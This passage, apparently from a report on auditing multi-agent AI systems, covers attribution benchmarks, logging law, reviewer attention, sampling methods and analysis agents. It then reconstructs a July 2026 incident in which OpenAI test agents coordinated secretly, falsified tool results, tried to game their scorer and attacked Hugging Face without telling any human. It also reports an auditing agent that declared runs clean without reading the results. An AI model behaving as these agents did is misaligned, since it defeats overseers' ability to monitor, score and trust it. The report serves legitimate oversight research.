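The auditor can avoid this by reusing the random draws from the original run. Changing the first step then has no effect, while changing the document still lowers the average by 0.5. But in the one run in ten where the final action goes against the document, changing the document has no effect either, because its direct and indirect influences cancel. To interpret an effect of zero, an auditor therefore needs a record of the original random draws. Mahale knows of no monitoring tool that records everything this analysis requires.

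### What recording the inputs adds

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* provides the best test of whether fuller records help. The researchers analysed the 184 failures in Who&When and judged that, for at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with the complete inputs and outputs of each step, which they recorded by placing a program between each system and its language model.

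A GPT-4o agent searched these records for the agent and step responsible. The researchers repeated the test without the inputs, without a description of the system, and without either. The description covered the task, the agents' roles, instructions and tools, and the system's code.

| What the reader had | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
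| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and system description | 66% | 30% |

The reported 76% improvement in finding the step is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Adding inputs gave a gain of 6 points for a reader who had only the outputs and 11 for a reader who also had the system description. Knowing both what an agent was given and what its job was probably helps a reader tell whether it used a fact wrongly. But with 220 failures, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

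Letting the reader rerun parts of the system helped less. The reader proposed up to three suspicious steps, changed the input to each and watched the next three steps, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The readers in all these tests also had the task's correct answer or test results, which an auditor often lacks. Without that information, step accuracy on the full records fell to 26.1%.

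Even full records didn't make early mistakes easy to find. In runs of Magentic-One, one of the three systems tested, GPT-4o read the records and found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An early planning mistake may not cause visible trouble until much later. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current models can probably make better use of these records.

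The benchmark also includes 44 failures by SWE-Agent, a single agent that writes software. With full records, the reader found the exact step in 29.6% of these, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. The records view predicts similar rates like these, but the comparison is weak because SWE-Agent did different tasks. The researchers also didn't report how much the inputs helped with each system, so we can't tell whether fuller records help more with teams or with single agents.

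### Records designed for an audit

Nian and colleagues turn the five parts of a defensible verdict into five dimensions of auditability, which the changed file helps to illustrate.

| Dimension | What the record must establish | In the changed-file example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened, in enough detail to reconstruct it | The planner opened the file and received 1,290 dollars |
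| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances, including retries, approvals and handoffs | The checker opened the file before or after the update |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed a stated rule | The ratio used was above 40% |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain of people and components behind the action | The researcher wrote the file and the scheduled job changed it |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed | Each log entry carries a signature |

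One framework defines four levels of integrity for records. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. The second level prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, each entry includes a hash linked to the previous entry, so a later change breaks the chain. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it. But a signed entry can still be false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which extends this framework, points out that the agent being controlled often records its own approvals, so it asks anyone making a claim about an agent to name who writes the records that would settle the claim.

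Nian and colleagues sort the tools for producing such evidence by when they work. Before deployment, developers can detect gaps by scanning code and settings. A scanner the researchers use found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. The scanner counted security problems, not missing records, so these results support the case for better auditing only indirectly.

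Developers can enforce rules during a run by passing every tool call through a gate. The gate allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record each time. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to respond.

Investigators can also try to recover missing information afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. Someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage, even if the names have been removed. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers stripped out all agent identifiers, it scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The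 company must install the signal before anything goes wrong, and the method can't restore a lost tool result or an overwritten file.

### Recording why an agent changed its conclusion

Even a complete list of inputs may not show which one changed an agent's conclusion. Li and colleagues propose recording each change as a separate entry. They use "belief" to mean a stored commitment that guides later action, without claiming that models believe things as people do. Each belief has a strength, a level of uncertainty, links to its evidence, a rating of the source's reliability and a score for how open it is to manipulation.

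When a new message arrives, a language model extracts the claim and proposes an update. The system traces the evidence to its origin, so two agents who cite the same credit report count as one source. It then calculates the quality of the evidence, q, from a score for direct support, e, and a score for the reliability of the source, s:

q = αe + βs,

where the weights α and β add up to 1 and α is larger. It compares this with the risk that something other than evidence is driving the change:

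m = (1 − q) × max(r, c),

where r measures pressure such as urgency or repetition, and c measures signs that several sources are acting together. A high m means strong pressure and weak evidence.

Suppose α is 0.7 and β is 0.3, and the planner tells the checker that "this looks like a refusal". If e is 0.1, s is 0.6 and the larger risk is 0.8, then q is 0.25 and m is 0.6. For a bank statement that scores 0.9 for both support and reliability and has a risk of 0.1, m is only 0.01. The system can accept, reduce, hold for checking or reject an update, and it saves the evidence and the decision in every case. An auditor could then see that the planner's remark had almost changed the checker's conclusion.

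Li and colleagues tested a prototype mainly as a defence. On 1,013 deceptive requests with images, it reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2%. In a larger follow-up, it wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. On 400 attacks involving tools and memory, it cut the agent's use of the attacker's tool from 6.5% of cases to zero. A simple list of trusted tools did equally well on that test.

None of this measures whether auditors can explain more decisions. The entries come from a language model's reading of a message, so they could be as unfaithful as any other stated reason. To test whether they are faithful, researchers could delete a recorded belief and see whether the agent's next decision changes. They could also give auditors the same failures with and without these entries and compare how many causes the auditors find.

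### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers, which develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, to build in the ability to log events throughout a system's lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these are events relevant to identifying risks or major modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, though banks and similar institutions can follow existing financial rules on records.

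The December 2027 start date for credit scoring applies to all high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The Act doesn't specify whether logs must include messages between agents. Mahale searched its rules on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems and found no mention of agents, multi-agent systems or orchestration. The Act treats a pipeline of several components as one AI system. A provider might still have to log messages that help to identify a risk, but it largely decides what detail to record. The Act sets a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

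A technical standard could fill the gap. The EU's request for one only refers back to Article 12, but a draft standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, and the final version may be more specific. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that Article 12 already requires more than ordinary system logs where people and AI work together, because those logs leave out delegation and human oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but still contain too little to support human oversight, which the Act requires separately.

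Since 2 August 2026, people adversely affected by certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, have had a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't require anyone to keep the logs that could support such an explanation until 16 months after that date. Even then, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for as little as six months. An auditor who arrives in the second year may therefore find a diagram of how the researcher agent reports to the planner agent, but no record of the messages it sent.

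### What fuller records cost

Storing the text is fairly cheap. Suppose a lender processes each loan application in 50 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, and every step receives everything written so far. The outputs total 50,000 tokens, but the inputs total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 1.3 million. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 5 megabytes per application, or 500 gigabytes for 100,000 applications. Most of this is repetition, so the lender could store each piece of text once and record which steps received it. Copies of every version of the lender's files and databases would take up far more space.

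Privacy is a harder problem. Full inputs would include applicants' bank statements, perhaps copied into the records of several agents. EU data protection law limits organisations to the personal data they need, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies that limit to the records an AI provider keeps. The lender could redact the amounts, but then nobody could recalculate the debt ratio. Replacing each amount with its hash wouldn't hide it well, because someone could hash every plausible amount until one matched. Nian and colleagues suggest encryption, redaction and selective recording, but acknowledge that they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

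TraceElephant avoided most of this by using public test tasks instead of real customers. The researchers still filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers, then inspected every record by hand, which a lender processing thousands of applications couldn't do.

Complete tool calls may also contain passwords or access keys. If the researcher sends a key with each request for a credit report, anyone who can read a log of the full requests can also read the key. Auditors need to know which account the agent used and what it was allowed to do, but not the key itself. Developers can keep keys in a separate service that adds them to requests after the requests are logged, so the log contains only the account's name. With several agents, they have to do this for every agent and tool, since one unprotected log is enough to expose a shared key.

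## Who can read logs of this size?

Fuller records also take longer to read. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it once. A thousand such transcripts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

Token counts can overstate how much an auditor has to read, because companies usually count all the text that goes into a model at each step, including text it has already processed. In the earlier storage example, a 50-step loan application had about 1.3 million tokens of input, but the agents wrote only 50,000 tokens of new text. An auditor who read each piece once would need two and a half hours instead of 64. Even so, a lender that handled 100,000 such applications a year would need 125 people reading full time.

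### How much more text do teams produce?

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own context, and the agents have to coordinate and summarise their results for one another. Anthropic's higher figure of 15 times compares multi-agent systems with ordinary chats. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, so on those figures teams used less than four times as many as single agents.

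*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares methods on one medical prediction task. A single agent used about 1,900 tokens per clinical note, while methods in which agents debated or judged one another's answers used 17,000 to 20,000. Running the single agent many times and combining its answers also used about 19,000, so some of the extra text comes from making more attempts, which a developer can do with one agent.

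The comparison changes when single agents and teams produce the same amount of text. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) matched the total reasoning text of the two at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a central coordinator took 27.7, and a team whose members could also message one another took 44.3. The paper also describes the teams' extra turns as a larger token budget, which is hard to reconcile with the matched totals, so the figures are more reliable as counts of turns. An auditor would have about as much reasoning to read in each case, but the teams' reasoning would be split across more turns.

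When the tasks differ, single-agent runs can use more tokens than multi-agent runs. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many because they had the heavier tasks.

Software can remove some of the repetition before anyone starts reading. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that teams of five code-review agents used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29% to 38% of those tokens were context the receiving agents didn't act on. Exact copies are easy to collapse. Deleting text merely because an agent seems to have ignored it is riskier, since that text may be evidence, such as a bank statement, that would have changed the decision.

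### How well do people review?

Most research on reviewers' attention comes from other kinds of work. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Relying on automated advice causes a different problem. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

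Frequent alerts also lose their effect. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety warnings in hospitals and clinics and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable. Security analysts reported a similar problem in surveys and interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). They attributed most of their false alarms to legitimate activity that had set off a rule that was working correctly. The study didn't measure how many real attacks they missed.

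None of these people were reading agent logs. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, an auditor can pause, search and go back, and often knows that something went wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still applies the findings on automation bias and decision fatigue to people who oversee agents, and argues that the volume of activity compounds as agents are added. This is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with other tasks.

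There is now direct evidence on how well people review agents' actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

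Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with the classifier, and the testers weren't working on projects of their own. The decline may also be partly because people who approve requests without reading them work faster and were more likely to reach 50. Still, 13.6% is so low that the reviewers could be reliable only if these problems had distorted the figure a great deal.

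According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users are switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The data fit that explanation, but they don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

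Approving a command mid-project differs from auditing a finished run, but people also miss errors when their job is to check the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

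*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied a task closer to log reading. Participants who saw a detailed list of an agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

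People may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. An auditor might likewise do better with a short account of each decision than with a record of every step. But a plan describes only what an agent intends to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

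Attentive reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a problem. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding reviewers would divide the reading among more people, but it would also produce more disputes to settle.

Many agents still do work short enough for people to follow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems. Of those systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Methods that work for ten steps may fail when a team of agents runs all night.

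### Choosing which parts to read

Random sampling is the simplest way to cut the reading, but it can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the lender's auditor reads 100 of its 100,000 applications, which takes 250 hours. If one application in a thousand contains a serious fault, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Auditors therefore need a way to find the parts most worth reading.

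Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose one for systems that are still running. Their program draws a graph of which outputs depend on which others. It then chooses a limited number of points at which a language model will inspect the work, giving priority to agents that nobody has checked recently and to outputs that many later steps rely on. Each output u gets the weight

w(u) = g(u) × d(u),

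where g is the number of rounds since an inspector last checked the agent that produced u, and d is the number of outputs that depend on u, counting u itself.

An unchecked error can affect everything downstream, so the program counts the weight of an output again for each later output it can reach. An inspection stops the count at that point. If S is the set of inspection points, the total unchecked exposure is

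J(S) = Σᵥ Σᵤ w(u),

where the inner sum covers v itself and every earlier output that can reach v without passing through an inspection point. The program repeatedly adds whichever point reduces J most, until it has used its budget. It must also inspect the agent that produces the final result, which counts towards the budget.

The four messages in the loan example form a chain from the planner's request to the checker's reply. If every agent was last inspected one round ago, J starts at 30.

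| Message | Weight | Reduction in J from inspecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's request | 4 | 12 |
| Researcher's report | 3 | 14 |
| Planner's draft | 2 | 9 |
| Checker's reply | 1 | 0 |

If only two inspections are allowed, one goes to the checker's reply, because it comes last, and the other to the researcher's report, which contains the wrong figure. The inspector reads everything since the previous inspection point, so it can also catch an error in the planner's request. But it will probably accept the 43% unless that material includes the bank statement.

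Wang and colleagues tested this on teams in which they told 20% of the agents to insert false claims or corrupt the results. On 150 reasoning questions, the sabotage cut accuracy from 92% to 39%. Inspecting a chosen 40% of the candidate points raised it to 86%, inspecting a random 40% raised it to 82%, and inspecting all the points raised it to 89%. Most of the benefit on this test therefore came from inspecting the work at all, and choosing the points added four percentage points. Choosing added more on a task in which agents developed research ideas, where the score was 0.90 with chosen points and 0.82 with random ones.

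Wang and colleagues measured how well the teams recovered, not what share of the false claims the inspectors caught. A team can reach the right answer despite a false claim that nobody noticed. Inspectors also raised false alarms on 4.67% of normal runs on the reasoning questions and 6% on the research task. When inspectors checked every point, these rates rose to 12% and 16%. Even at the lowest rate, 100,000 sound loan applications would produce about 4,700 false alarms.

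The formula can also miss harmful actions that no later step depends on. These actions get the lowest possible value for d, and inspecting them doesn't reduce J at all. If the researcher emailed an applicant's bank statement to a stranger and no agent used the result, the formula would give no basis for selecting that email, although it could be the most harmful action in the run. A company could fix this by always inspecting certain kinds of action, such as sending data outside the organisation.

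An auditor who arrives later can't stop or repair the run, but could use the same ranking to decide what to read first. That would require a record of which outputs depended on which. A graph drawn only from messages would leave out influences such as the scheduled job that changed the researcher's file.

### Having AI agents read the log

Another response to the volume is an analysis agent, an AI agent that reads and summarises other agents' records for an investigator. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this on simulated company workflows. In one workflow, several customer service agents could each pay compensation up to a limit, but together they were not supposed to pay any one customer more than 40 dollars a quarter. The agents broke the shared limit in 47 of 60 runs. In one case, agents in four roles paid a total of 54.99 dollars, but each payment was within the limit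 for that role, so a reviewer who checked the payments one at a time could have approved them all.

The analysis agent received the messages, tool calls, results and company policies, but the researchers did not tell it which failure they were looking for. It had to report, in a strict format, the handoff where the problem arose, how the problem spread, the resulting violation and the steps that proved it. A program then checked that every cited step existed and contained the quoted words.

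Ma and colleagues ran 100 audits, and 44 of these were on runs that contained the failure the workflow was designed to provoke. They repeated the audits with other models, and also had the original model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat them in free text.

| Analysis agent | Runs with the target failure in which it reported a problem | Runs without the target failure in which it reported a problem | Findings with fully checkable citations |
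|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, strict format | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 | 80 of 81 (98.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict format | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 | 83 of 85 (97.6%) |
| Kimi K2.6, strict format | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 | 70 of 73 (95.9%) |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, strict format | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 21 of 28 (75.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 of 44 | 42 of 56 | 42 of 87 (48.3%) |

The runs in the second column of results lacked the target failure but weren't necessarily free of other problems, so the findings there may not be false alarms. In one run, the compensation stayed under the limit, but an agent promised a customer a fixed price without having any tool that could set one. A later ticket listed the promise as "confirmed still active", although a search just beforehand had returned no record of it. The study therefore can't provide a false alarm rate, which would require runs that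 people had already checked and found sound.

The format may not account for all of the rise from 48.3% to 98.8%, because the free-text version also lacked the investigation tools and the program that checked reports before submission. The free-text version quoted the record about 11 times per finding but often didn't say which step a quotation came from. It detected the target failures about as well as the strict version did, so the stricter procedure mainly made findings easier for someone else to look up.

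A checkable citation lets readers confirm that the quoted words appear where the report says they do, but the finding can still be wrong. Suppose an analysis agent reviews the loan refusal after the scheduled job has changed the researcher's file. It reports that the planner broke the 40% rule, citing the refusal and the file's repayments of 1,050 dollars. Both citations pass the check, but the finding is false because the file listed repayments of 1,290 dollars when the planner read it. Accurate citations can also be one-sided, for example if the agent leaves out a later step that corrected an error.

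Ma and colleagues recognise the difference and separately assess whether the cited steps support each finding. A language model made this assessment for the 37 findings from runs without the target failure and accepted all of them. The researchers report checking only four of these themselves against the original records. The same model also accepted all 73 such findings from two other versions of the analysis agent. It may have been right every time, but a better test of its judgement would include findings known to be wrong. In a later round of audits, the researchers assessed 30 unexpected findings themselves and concluded that two had no established harmful effect.

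An agent can also produce a well-formed report without reading the record. Grok produced valid reports in 97 of 100 audits but missed 26 of the 44 target failures. Its transcripts showed that it had started inspection commands and then declared runs clean before the output arrived. The analysis agents that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research used to study the July 2026 attack also made errors. Investigators therefore need to keep the analysis agents' records too.

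The main version of the audit took only about seven minutes per run and processed 304,000 input tokens on average, including anything it read more than once. When the researchers gave it a simple map of which agents had exchanged messages, it used 22% fewer input tokens than without one and found the same target failures. But the results don't extend to transcripts of a million tokens, and readers in other studies did much worse on long logs. Ma and colleagues also didn't test single-agent runs, so they can't say whether an analysis agent would find one long transcript easier than several connected ones.

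People still have to judge what the analysis agent reports. In the main test, it reported 81 findings across 77 of the 100 runs. Step references let a person go straight to the evidence for each finding, which could save most of the reading. But they could also encourage misplaced trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Someone would also have to read a sample of the runs in which the agent found nothing, because it gives no step references for failures it misses.

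## What investigators reconstructed from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026, three investigators relied on analysis agents to study an attack that other AI agents had carried out the month before. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software, using a test called ExploitGym in which each agent must exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared service they used to install software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of its internal systems.

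OpenAI was running a large multi-agent system that nobody had designed, though it thought it was running single agents, each with its own transcript. A reviewer who opened one transcript would have found references to other agents, but would have needed hundreds more transcripts to understand them.

### What each investigator could see

Of the investigators, Hugging Face had the least information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an "autonomous agent framework". The company used a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. But it didn't know which model the attackers were using. It thought this might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an unrestricted one that anyone could download.

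OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating what seemed to be separate incidents until they matched their records. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the company's agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

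Hugging Face published a fuller timeline a week later. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions from a computer outside both companies. The agents had taken over this computer and used it as a base. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The log held commands but not the reasoning behind them, so Hugging Face had to infer the motive and concluded that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. This inference was reasonable because the only customer content the attacker had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

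The summary also refers to the attacker in the singular, as "the agent". When hundreds of agents send commands through the same outside computer, their activity probably looks much like that of one agent.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research had better evidence about the agents' motives. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them.

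The agents' beliefs explain why. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into its target. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. More solutions wouldn't have solved that problem, but information about the scorer might have. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated. Nobody could have discovered this mistaken belief from the commands alone.

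METR also had analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
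| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. On these figures, Hugging Face identified a real motive that most of the agents shared, but not the main one. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, is closer to Hugging Face's account and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

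METR's investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, and they found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The better evidence for their view is that the agents could already calculate the flags. An agent with the right answer has little reason to steal it, though it might still have reason to look at how another agent reached that answer legitimately.

### What the messages added

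Investigators used the messages to work out which agents had organised what. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board after concluding that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent sent it a file of notes so that it could take over. METR calls the second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name.

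PHASEONE[big] divided the work of deceiving the scorer among hundreds of agents. It sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their chances of passing.

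PHASEONE[big] was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The search for a way in began on 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c found some on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent repeated the method and published it. The share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Two more agents, JAN183411 and LILY, took on the job of assigning the others to different parts of the attack.

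A log of commands would have included the discovery on 11 July but not the request that led to it. Even with the request, it is hard to identify the single decisive step that failure attribution looks for. If 38148c had stopped, another agent looking for credentials might have found some. Most agents also didn't need an order to join, since only a quarter of the 100 in the table gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

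In some cases the record covers a whole exchange, including the reasons on both sides. One agent found that it could send email from the outside computer, considered asking a dataset's owner for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. 38148c vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The first agent then told itself not to send the email, for the same reason. As far as 38148c's chain of thought shows, its message gave its actual objection. METR didn't measure how often messages did so.

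The investigators could also trace how ideas spread. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent made one because the main list had become too long, and it seems to have had the idea independently. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes a different agent inspected it and copied the design. The board records when each mailbox appeared, but the investigators needed the agents' reasoning to tell whether an agent had copied the idea or come up with it independently.

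OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents given these tasks were apparently the most likely to look for another way to pass. They also had more time to find the board, because OpenAI had given some agents very large budgets, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join.

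The agents' chains of thought were the main evidence that they understood they were breaking the rules. In one, an agent described the attack as outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one. An auditor therefore can't rely on agents to report one another.

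Much of what the investigators learned about motives came from these chains of thought, which a single agent can also produce. The messages were more useful for tracing roles, assignments and influence.

### Reading the board

The part of Artifactory that contained the board had about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million of these began with "zz", the prefix the agents used to keep their messages at the top of the list. Most were fragments of files, because an entry could hold only a short text, so agents split anything longer. METR pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. It could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files it had firmly identified, or 77%, and inspected far fewer.

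At 20 seconds per message, one person could read the 63,000 messages in about 350 hours. Reading the transcripts would have taken decades, because many were several million tokens long.

People couldn't understand many of the messages without the transcripts, even though the messages look like the practical record to audit. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Using the sender's transcript, the investigators could work out that the agent was asking for ideas because the flaw it had to exploit produced output that the rest of the program never used. Other agents often seemed to understand messages like this at once. METR suggests this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks, so they already shared most of the context.

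Human readers made mistakes that the agents probably didn't. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They never found out what some phrases meant. At first they were unsure whether each name belonged to one agent throughout, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to add digital signatures. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. For the rest, the investigators had to trace the author through the transcripts.

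### Measuring what was missing

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in the result of a command. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. However, the test mostly covered stretches with many known times, and the worst prediction was off by about nine hours. Errors that large could reverse the order of two events. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method spread, but METR notes that wrong timestamps could explain this apparent order.

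The investigators used the board to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, but found only three of those agents. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger test, which suggested that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

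OpenAI responded by handing over 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then traced another 100 messages through the combined set. They found the exact action behind 93 of them. For another six they found the likely author but not the action, and they couldn't trace the last one at all. METR concludes that its transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because the sample was only 100 messages, that estimate is uncertain by several percentage points. The rest of the activity was missing because some transcripts ended early or lost material when an agent's computing environment reset.

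Auditors benefit from having messages as well as transcripts. A message from an agent whose transcript is missing is evidence that the transcript exists somewhere, and an auditor can ask for it. If the agents had never communicated, nothing in the 285 transcripts would have shown that hundreds more were missing.

The check works only for agents that used the board. Some agents also exchanged information through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory was in the part the investigators studied, and METR's own searches suggest that other channels carried only a small share.

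### Falsified tool records

METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. The agents were testing whether they could fool a scorer they imagined, and the investigators found no agent that reasoned about using the falsified results to deceive people.

All the cases METR found were small and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead, and the agent noted in its chain of thought that the test had worked. The transcripts also included the steps agents took to prepare the falsifications. But a better falsification would be harder to notice, so METR can't rule out that it missed some. Its first search for deceptive behaviour found none of the falsifications, and a later search designed specifically to find them missed at least one known case.

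A separate search found no attempts by the agents to falsify their chains of thought, although a scorer that read full transcripts would have seen those too. METR isn't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may not have expected a scorer to look there. Their reasoning exposed false entries in a record that auditors would normally trust more. This check would stop working if agents learned to expect a scorer to read their reasoning.

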